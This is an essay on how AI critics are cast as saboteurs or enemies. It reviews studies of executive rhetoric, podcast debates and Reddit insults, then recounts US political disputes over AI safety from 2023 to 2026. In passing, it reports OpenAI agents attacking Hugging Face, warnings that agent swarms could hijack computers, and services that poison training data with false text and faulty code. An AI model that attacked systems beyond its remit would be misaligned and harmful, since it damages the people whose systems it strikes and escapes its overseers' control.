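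An appeal to inevitability presents critics as irrelevant rather than wrong. It is fair when the speaker offers a forecast with reasons, such as "if American companies stop, Chinese ones will carry on". One test is to ask the speaker what could prevent the outcome. If he says nothing could but still employs lobbyists, one possible explanation is hyperstition, in which belief in a prediction helps make it true. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes Land's remark that in capitalist economics "confidence acts as an effective tonic". Pessimists make the same appeal when they say superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, which implies that safety researchers are irrelevant, just as Land's position implies that legislators are.

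The harshest of the six is to call the critic an enemy or a traitor. This charge of sabotage is occasionally accurate. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes services that feed deliberately false text and faulty code to the programs that collect training data for AI. Whatever their reasons, the people who run these services intend to damage AI models. The test is whether the accusation rests on something the critic did or only on her opinion. A scientist who signs a petition for a moratorium has shown only that she wants one. If the accuser would have to call everyone who sincerely agreed with her a traitor too, the、accusation reveals nothing about her intentions. The commenter who called AI's builders traitors to their own species also fails this test.

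### How seven AI leaders answer concerns

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) counts several of these moves in essays by people who run or finance AI companies. Pérez-Urbina uses "techno-supremacy" to mean excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems. He listed 19 powerful people and searched for op-eds, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. He found 32 and kept two by each of the seven authors who had written most on the subject: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

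He then went through the 14 texts sentence by sentence. Twelve of his codes mark expressions of the doctrine, such as a promise of utopia or a claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Each has an opposite, for sentences that contradict it. Another ten codes mark how a text responds to concerns about AI:

| Response | What the sentence does | Counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
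| Dismissal | Blames a concern on ignorance or fear-mongering without answering it | For the doctrine | 2 |
| Minimisation | Treats a concern as minor, rare or exaggerated | For | 2 |
| Technical solution | Proposes a mainly technological remedy | For | 2 |
| Deflection | Changes the subject, shifts blame or attacks the critic | For | 1 |
| Reframing | Presents a concern as neutral or even beneficial | For | 1 |
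| Refutation | Gives an argument against a concern | For | 1 |
| Justification | Accepts that a concern may be real but says the benefits outweigh it | For | 1 |
| Acknowledging criticism | Mentions a concern that other people have raised | For | 1 |
| Acknowledging risk | Mentions a concern of the author's own | Against | 1 |
| Non-technical solution | Proposes a remedy such as a law | Against | 2 |

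Pérez-Urbina combined the counts into two scores. *Adherence* is the total for the doctrine minus the total against it. *Balance* is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so it runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

His worked example is an imaginary text of 2,000 words. Six sentences present technology as the driver of progress, which has a weight of 2, and four overemphasize efficiency, which has a weight of 1. That makes three and two sentences per thousand words, so the text scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. He adds 2 for responding to concerns in ways that support the doctrine, for a total of 10. Sentences that contradict the doctrine score 1, and responses that work against it score 4, for a total of 5. Adherence is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5/15, or 0.33. He would call the text moderately balanced and in favour of the doctrine.

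The typical text in his collection favoured the doctrine moderately and was fairly one-sided. Ten of the 14 combined the promise of utopia with the claim that technology drives progress. Together, these ideas come close to the destiny claim, with human prosperity as the outcome. Andreessen's two essays gave the most one-sided support. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* contained the most dismissals and was the only text that acknowledged no concerns.

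But the seven authors differed, and Andreessen's essays alone give a poor idea of how AI executives write. Amodei's remarks to a government summit on AI safety in 2023 were strongly against the doctrine. Khosla's 2017 essay was almost neutral, while his 2024 essay was strongly in favour. Pérez-Urbina describes Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and a 2024 article by Suleyman as "benign techno-optimism", because they promise a great deal from technology but also say that progress depends on laws, institutions and human choices.

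### How much the scores can show

The weights affect the results, and Pérez-Urbina chose them himself. He gave more weight to ideas he considers central to the doctrine and responses he considers forceful. If sentences about technology driving progress counted once instead of twice in his example, adherence would fall from 5 to 2.

Some of the weights also make the scores a poor measure of how a text treats critics. Refutation and deflection both count 1, so answering a critic with data raises a text's score as much as insulting her. Offering a technical safeguard counts 2, the same as calling the concern scaremongering. Pérez-Urbina found that 13 of the 14 texts acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that supported the doctrine, and he calls the pairing of a risk with a technological remedy "particularly insidious". It may be insidious if the remedy doesn't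 work, but an author whose remedy works has solved the problem he named. The counts of dismissal and deflection are better evidence about the treatment of critics than the combined scores.

Pérez-Urbina, the study's only author, reports no second coder and no measure of whether another reader would have coded the sentences the same way. This matters because some of his readings are debatable. For example, Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Pérez-Urbina argues that the confident tone makes this sound inevitable or highly likely, but another coder might have given more weight to the word "can".

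Pérez-Urbina also finds that authors dismissed, deflected, minimised or reframed concerns more after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Four of the five texts in which authors did this most came out after the launch, but so did ten of all 14 texts, so a random five would usually include three or four later ones. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would rise 23 per cent of the time. Pérez-Urbina warns that an author's two texts may differ because he wrote them for different audiences. The shift may be real, but 14 texts are too few to establish it.

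The study left out tweets and interviews, so it covers nothing by Elon Musk, who had published no qualifying essay. It probably also misses much of the crudest language about critics, because people are more careful in an op-ed than in a quick post. The study therefore can't show how often these leaders say "doomer" or "decel".

Pérez-Urbina openly calls his paper "an anti-TSD piece of discourse from a concerned techno-optimist" (TSD is the techno-supremacy doctrine). He also compares the doctrine to a contagion that can "infect" well-meaning efforts. Guillaume Verdon likewise uses the language of disease when he calls doomerism a mind virus.

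### Where the two sides part ways

If critics of AI were mainly hostile to progress, or its supporters indifferent to human survival, the two sides would disagree most about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in nearly every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises guests gave for each, and to sort those premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

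For existential risk, the researchers formed 9,182 pairs by matching every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different guest. They used the models to find the points on which each pair conflicted, and then the *root* disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. Of these root disagreements, 40 per cent were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts, and only 11 per cent about values. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39 per cent.

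The researchers compare two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually and that people will develop defences as it does, including personal AI assistants that block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. He concludes that losing control is inevitable, but he gives reasons that LeCun can dispute. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so it would be wrong to call LeCun indifferent to human life or Yampolskiy an enemy of it.

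Pessimists also gave slightly more premises for each conclusion than optimists, averaging 5.9 against 5.5 across all topics. This counts against the idea that pessimists on this podcast offered only fear, though it doesn't make their arguments better. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had more to prove. When the researchers controlled for topic, the two sides used a similar mix of facts, forecasts and values.

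The pattern varies across questions about AI. In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, because people disagreed about whether a friendship with a machine counts as a friendship.

These figures can't safely be applied to everyone. Fridman's guests are mostly experts who have agreed to talk politely for hours. The models also began by summarising each guest's reasoning and removing digressions, which would also remove many insults. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had supplied. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but they did not check the later step, in which models decided what the disagreements were about.

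Koçak and colleagues cite some independent support. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months, long enough for unstated values to come out, and also traced their dispute mainly to disagreements about forecasts and cause and effect. Few of the experts changed their minds. The finding probably fits Andreessen and most of his critics, since both want people to survive and prosper, but it fits successionists badly because they disagree with almost everyone about whether humanity's replacement would be a loss.

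### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues object to describing the debate as a contest between two sides. They were writing after March 2023, when an open letter called on AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Some of the sharpest critics of the letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, were researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies but thought it ignored the harm those companies were already doing.

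Journalists and researchers began calling the two groups "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow and colleagues argue that both names mislead, because a duty to future generations is an ethical idea and a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software is a failure of safety. They think the groups differ most over how likely AI is to escape human control, but also in their priorities. They find that both groups want stronger regulation and distrust technology companies' promises to behave responsibly.

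Many people belong to neither group. Bristow and colleagues mention effective accelerationists, followers of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, open-source programmers, security specialists, investors, and people outside rich countries, among others. A person's view on one question also doesn't determine their view on another, so someone can be a "doomer" without being a "decel".

Bristow and colleagues did not measure how many people hold each combination of views. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every remark they report. Their main point needs only a few clear examples, though, and it also applies to the text analysts. Pérez-Urbina's scale measures only how far someone is for or against the doctrine, so it gives a critic of surveillance and a critic of superintelligence the same kind of score.

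### Insults on Reddit

Among ordinary users, the conflict over AI is often personal. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2026. After removing deleted and very short posts, they used an AI model to judge whether each of the remaining 336,000 or so was toxic and, if so, whom or what it attacked. A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion. Criticism of a company or product counted only if it was insulting.

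In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or arguing about AI, 30.0 per cent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in general AI communities. In pro-AI communities, 67.2 per cent of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. In anti-AI communities, 46.5 per cent attacked people who support it, and most of the rest attacked other targets such as AI systems and companies. Multiplying these shares by the overall rates of toxicity shows that about 24 per cent of all posts in pro-AI communities attacked the other side, compared with about 14 per cent in anti-AI ones.

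The evidence does not show that supporters of AI are ruder than its opponents. The difference in toxicity between pro-AI and anti-AI communities was not statistically significant when the researchers treated each community as one observation. Also, 94 per cent of the pro-AI posts came from one community, DefendingAIArt. In communities where both sides argue, 39 per cent of toxic posts were aimed at one side and 41 per cent at the other.

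Most of these people were arguing about AI-generated images. On the anti-AI side too, the biggest communities included several for artists and people annoyed by such images, while one called AIDangers supplied less than 4 per cent of the posts. The community named after the singularity, where one would expect to find people who look forward to superintelligence, was one of the four general communities that were mostly civil. The figures are therefore good evidence that people insult each other over AI, but they are only weak evidence of how believers in a cosmic destiny treat their critics.

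Three human annotators judged about a quarter of the posts the model labelled toxic to be non-toxic, and the model missed about a fifth of the posts they considered toxic. A post can also be toxic without accusing anyone of sabotage, as in "You people can't draw", and a polite post claiming that safety researchers secretly work for a monopoly might not count as toxic. Zhang and colleagues recorded the targets of insults but not the words used, so they can't say whether "doomer" and "decel" are spreading.

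In the communities devoted to the conflict, the share of toxic posts rose from 24.3 per cent in 2023 to 30.3 per cent in 2024, then stayed roughly level, even as the number of posts grew enormously. In March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator that people used to imitate the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, the number of posts rose by 141 per cent but the toxic share hardly changed. Big events seem to bring more people into the quarrel without making each of them angrier.

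Counts like these treat every post equally, although most posts reach very few people. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) scored posts about AI and job losses by how widely they spread. The median score was 1,483 for posts from the business side and 220 for posts from the workers' side. If the same is true of arguments about superintelligence, far more people will see an executive's description of his critics than the critics' replies. But executives usually have more followers than people who have just lost their jobs, so the gap doesn't show that X favours one argument over the other.

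## Disputes in which critics were treated as saboteurs, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, people with the power to take away jobs or contracts have also described critics of AI as wreckers or enemies. Among them are investors, a secretary of war and the president of the United States. Their accusations can therefore do harm that an insult on Reddit rarely does. Very few of them based the accusation on a belief about where the universe is heading.

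### Five quarrels before 2026

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley concluded that believers in AI doom had tried to wreck the company. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the world's path to the benefits of AI. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days. Toner later said that he had kept important facts from the directors, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about safety or the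 pace of development.

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the model down. Opponents had some serious objections, especially that developers of open-source models can't shut down copies that other people are running. But some also told start-up founders that they might go to prison for honest mistakes, although the bill's only prison penalty was for knowingly lying to the state. Others accused Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill through its political arm, of a hidden motive because he had co-founded a company that would sell safety services. Hendrycks gave up his stake and invited the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed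 the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had said he was afraid of what he was helping to build. Sacks blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei answered that the Californian law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

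The same month, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, and the company wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Encode said he did not fund it. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* mentions that OpenAI also accused the Midas Project, another watchdog, of being a covert front for Musk.

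In four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn, Peter Thiel argued that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would take over the world by promising to save it from catastrophe. According to recordings that newspapers obtained, he said this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and he named Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type. Part of his worry is reasonable, because a government strong enough to stop AI everywhere could do a great deal of harm. But nobody can defend themselves against his accusation, since his Antichrist also talks about safety and appears to mean well. Thiel's account of where history may be going leads to a tyranny he wants to prevent, and it does not treat superintelligence as the goal. He has also funded some of what he now fears, since The New Republic counts both him and Musk among those who have funded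 parts of effective altruism.

### A supply-chain risk

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human control. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer thinks this refusal may be why the Trump administration targeted the company again in September. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of Defense, complaining that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

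Hegseth's department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which American law defines as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation, objecting to the idea that the government could brand an American company a potential "saboteur" for disagreeing with it. A saboteur would not have stated its terms openly and argued about them, as Anthropic did. The department could still fairly have dropped Anthropic as a supplier for refusing to sell what it wanted.

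In the statements quoted below, Trump and his officials and allies did not use the word "sabotage", but some of them made the charge in other words.

### A resignation and an essay

The largest dispute began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. But Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, guesses that most people who began to worry that autumn did so because of a resignation.

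Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns general skills from large amounts of data. He wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Prospect, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, backed him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent. Coxon accused his employers of recklessness, but he didn't say they wanted anyone to die.

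That weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei starts by making the case for AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He then argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

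1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access of the kind its own employees have, so that they can check whether it does what it says.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

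Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents more capable than OpenAI's might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic adopted the first step of his plan on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the call to slow down, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what it produced.

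Many people objected without calling anyone an enemy. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was boasting to investors about a possible $30 trillion market, and argued that the industry should not police itself. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued in *Prospect* that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave the companies' real power alone. Others found Amodei far too timid. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to race, while its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate".

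### "Revolutionaries"

On Monday 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he said that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it. A few hours later he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage with Sacks at a live recording of Sacks's podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that the robots "will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

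In his harshest post, reproduced by Mother Jones, Trump wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for the neighbourhood are the same people who warned about climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries, but Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that the public would soon learn they were working for people who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind".

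Trump accused critics of serving an evil cause and a hidden master, which is the full sabotage charge. His only evidence was that they had been wrong before about the climate, but the climate is warming. He also grouped people who have little to do with each other. A farmer who objects to the noise of a data centre may never have thought about superintelligence, and Musk, who builds enormous data centres, had just agreed with Amodei.

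Trump's posts don't claim that superintelligence is the universe's destiny. He denies that machines will take over, so he is nearly the opposite of a successionist. He wants to beat China and keep the economy growing. Forlini adds that his administration feared a slowdown would bring down the stock market, which AI shares had been holding up.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Department of War joined the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign on X. It posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" above the campaign's signature line that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". On 16 September, according to Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026), it posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the promise that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) describes the campaign as casting effective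 altruists as "the enemy", Semafor's phrase rather than the administration's.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the call for a slowdown came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In another appearance he spoke of "extinction, death-cult-like philosophies" and called the warnings a "coordinated campaign to scare people" into decisions that would benefit established companies. He nearly erased Andreessen's distinction between sincere Baptists and self-interested bootleggers. If the campaigners belong to a death cult, they presumably believe what they say. Companies may still profit from their sincerity, but that depends on whether a particular rule would protect those companies, and Michael did not name one.

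Vice President JD Vance was milder. He told reporters it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to beg for regulation and seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Suspicion of companies that ask for rules is healthy, and Vance also said he had some concerns about AI and wanted to regulate it sensibly.

The New York Post went after the critics personally. It described effective altruists as woke globalists and then ran a story about the love life of Nate Soares, who had co-written a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Mother Jones observes that the Post barely discussed the book.

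### The memo and the Marxists

A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then began to circulate in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also named Amodei among the people who built the network, and called his family's connections to it "The Anthropic knot".

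The line about priorities caricatures real views. Many effective altruists think that a child's life matters equally in Ohio and in Malawi, that the suffering of shrimp counts for something, and that future people matter. Voters are entitled to dislike these opinions, but none of them bears on whether Amodei's evaluators would make AI safer. The memo also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly tying any of them to Amodei. One source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that he embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" at odds with America First, and a senior official said that he was "a little too weird" for Trump.

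Sacks, who by then co-chaired a White House council on technology, said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could handicap America against its competitors. The phrase suggests that these groups keep warning of a danger because they make their living from it. Andreessen made the same complaint about paid critics.

Yáñez-Richards reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Sankar argued that Lenin's party claimed special knowledge of the inevitable course of history, while effective altruists claim special knowledge of humanity's probable course, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good.

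By comparing the critics to Leninists, Sankar accuses them of claiming to know destiny. The comparison fits anyone who is certain that superintelligence will kill us, and any small group that wants to decide for everyone. It fits Amodei badly, because he says the risk depends on what people choose to do, and he asked for laws and outside inspectors. Giving a probability also differs from claiming a law of history, just as a doctor who tells a smoker that he has a one-in-ten chance of lung cancer isn't saying the cancer is inevitable. The comparison fits Guillaume Verdon better, since he calls progress inevitable, though he wants fewer restraints on people.

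### What the accused replied

Singer, whose 1972 article on famine helped inspire effective altruism, at first thought the Department of War's slogan was satire. He wondered why a defence department had nothing better to do than oppose people who try to help others efficiently. He pointed to GiveWell, which recommends charities and estimates that the $2.6 billion it has directed to them will save more than 340,000 lives. In his view, Michael never explained what was dystopian about any of this. Singer also objected to how he was treated in the memo, which he describes as an opposition research file. It called him the movement's philosophical reference point and brought up his most controversial opinions on other subjects, without showing that they had influenced anyone in the movement.

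He is a useful witness because he has often said that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61 per cent would have spent the movement's resources on the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 per cent on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He admits that concern about AI has since grown a great deal, both inside and outside the movement.

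Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he conceded that "our ideas are just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that the movement should explain itself better. He agreed that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said that global health and development have received much more money for years. The centre supports the movement without directing it, and the movement has no leader, so it is hard for anyone to answer on its behalf or to identify who would direct a conspiracy.

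Anthropic's leaders mostly responded by distancing themselves from effective altruism. Dario Amodei says he is not a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, said in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term. This isn't very convincing, given their personal ties to the movement. In The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, AFP notes that GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky is Dario's former roommate and Daniela's husband. He also works at Anthropic. The company would have done better to say that many of its people came from the movement and that their arguments should be judged on their merits.

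In a leader that appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist complained that opponents of AI doomerism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". It credited effective altruists with foreseeing how fast AI would progress, and noted that many recent accidents resembled stories on their blogs from years earlier. But it was alarmed that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with the technology. This criticism is better than the administration's because it concerns power they actually have.

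### What the money shows

Nobody seriously disputes that effective altruists have paid for a large part of the work on AI safety. According to New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation*, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife have given away more than $1 billion through Open Philanthropy. Scribner adds that the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, worth $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed in a huge fraud, led a larger round in 2022.

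The most detailed case for a coordinated campaign is Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which the Stanford Review published in October. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown and concentrates on the July letter. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped to organise it, and he traces both to effective altruism:

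| Link that Wang reports | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Page Hedley of Guidelight has used the movement's online forum since 2015 and spoke at its conference in 2016 | He has belonged to the movement, or been close to it, for a decade |
| Hedley was a director in 2024 and 2025 of Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund | Very little, since FTX collapsed in 2022, before he arrived |
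| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | The same donor supports several groups in his circle |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | Little, because the institute exists to promote technological progress |
| Adler gave money to a political committee that Anthropic largely finances through another group | He and Anthropic wanted some of the same candidates to win |
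| Encode publishes a list of its donors, who include Survival and Flourishing, a fund close to Tallinn | A donor who fears AI pays for a group that wants AI laws |

The same few donors and friends appear throughout these links. Groups that depend on one donor may be slow to criticise companies that donor has invested in, and a journalist may quote three of these groups as independent experts when one donor may fund all three. Readers deserve to know about such ties.

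They don't show that 1,300 people signed something they disbelieved. The campaign also can't have been premeditated in the sense that matters most, because it depended on an accident that OpenAI had every reason to want to avoid. Campaigners often prepare material for events they don't cause, as fire safety groups do for building fires.

Wang also notes that two congressmen, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that Anthropic is among the top sources of donations to both. Federal law bars companies from donating directly to candidates, so such rankings count donations from their employees and political committees. The donations may well have helped Anthropic get a hearing, but Lieu justified his bill by citing the Hugging Face attack, which did happen.

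Similar questions surround Coxon. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, says that DEY, a communications firm that has worked with prominent people who fear AI, was seeking interviews for him the day after he resigned, so somebody may have planned the publicity. That would not make him wrong about what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported him under his own name.

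People with a stake in AI have also funded Trump and his projects. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to Trump and organisations connected with him, and Huang contributed to Trump's new White House ballroom. Anyone who dismisses a researcher's warning because of a grant from Moskovitz should dismiss Trump's reassurance for the same reason.

### Working for whom?

Trump said in September that the public would soon find out whom the critics worked for. The investigations that followed traced the critics' money mainly to American technology fortunes. The closest they came to finding a foreign paymaster was Jaan Tallinn, a private citizen of Estonia, which is a U.S. ally.

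An accuser would need evidence of payments, instructions or secret contacts to show that someone serves a foreign power. The pseudonymous investigator DataRepublican, who was about to publish a map of the movement's network, relied instead on an inference from its doctrine. DataRepublican argued that effective altruists regard extinction as infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it justifies anything, including "joining hands with Democrats and China". This shows only what someone who applied that reasoning very naively might do. Bankman-Fried's fraud shows that someone in the movement could talk himself into a serious crime, but he was not working for China. Many arguments for caution also don't depend on tiny chances. For example, Charles Jones's estimates of what safety is worth count only people alive today and start from risks of several per cent.

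China's reaction also counts against the charge. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Governments sometimes publicly denounce proposals that suit them, so this isn't proof. But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which an agent of Beijing would be unlikely to campaign for. Wilcox attacks him for this position, complaining that he compared selling chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

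A reasonable argument similar to Trump's is that if America slowed down and China did not, Chinese companies might take the lead, whatever anyone had intended. Amodei accepts this, so he wants a slowdown that does not let China overtake America. People can disagree with him about whether such a policy would work without calling him a traitor.

The accusers also disagree about who is directing the critics. OpenAI suspected some of its critics of secretly acting for Musk, Wilcox thinks the campaign serves Anthropic, and Trump pointed to China.

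### The worried people in the White House

Some of the officials closest to Trump privately shared the critics' concerns. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to scrap an order that would have put new AI models through a longer government review. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were unhappy. Bessent feared that AI cyberattacks could cripple the banks. At Wiles and Bessent's urging, Trump later signed a weaker version of the order.

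Wiles, Bessent and other officials then met almost daily to discuss the dangers. A senior official described Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that could help with cyberattacks, as a "red flashing light". Demis Hassabis of Google proposed an industry-funded body to set standards, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg talked Trump out of it, partly because they thought the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

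A former hedge-fund manager and a Republican campaign strategist had also come to think that AI might be dangerous enough to need oversight. They seem to have been persuaded by concerns about bank security and by one alarming model. Neither has any evident interest in the philosophical sect sometimes blamed for the fear of AI, so the sect's influence can't be the whole explanation for that fear.

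Some officials meanwhile examined Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit personally from blocking regulation. His firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and ethics rules had required it to sell only some of its AI investments. Sacks had accused Anthropic of similar self-interest.

Sacks also came closer than anyone else in the administration to a destiny claim. "Trying to stop it is like ordering the tides to stop," he said of technology. Smith (2026) treats this remark as technological determinism in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*. But Sacks went on to say that "we might as well be the leader", so he was thinking about a race between countries. His conduct also suggests that he doesn't quite believe technology is unstoppable, since he called the president at the last minute to protect it.

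### After September

The word "hoax" soon became harder to defend. On 28 September, OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model because it seemed too dangerous in tests. The next day, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. He had thus accepted, at least on paper, a little of what the supposed conspirators wanted.

In November, after Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Wilcox urged Congress to resist Anthropic's "trillion-dollar cartel". The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, alleged that effective altruist organisations pay recent graduates to attend Harvard classes and pose as undergraduates while recruiting. If the recruiters do pose as students, that is dishonest, and the magazine is right to object. Churches and political parties also use most of the other methods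 it describes, such as paid organisers and help with finding jobs, when they recruit on campuses.

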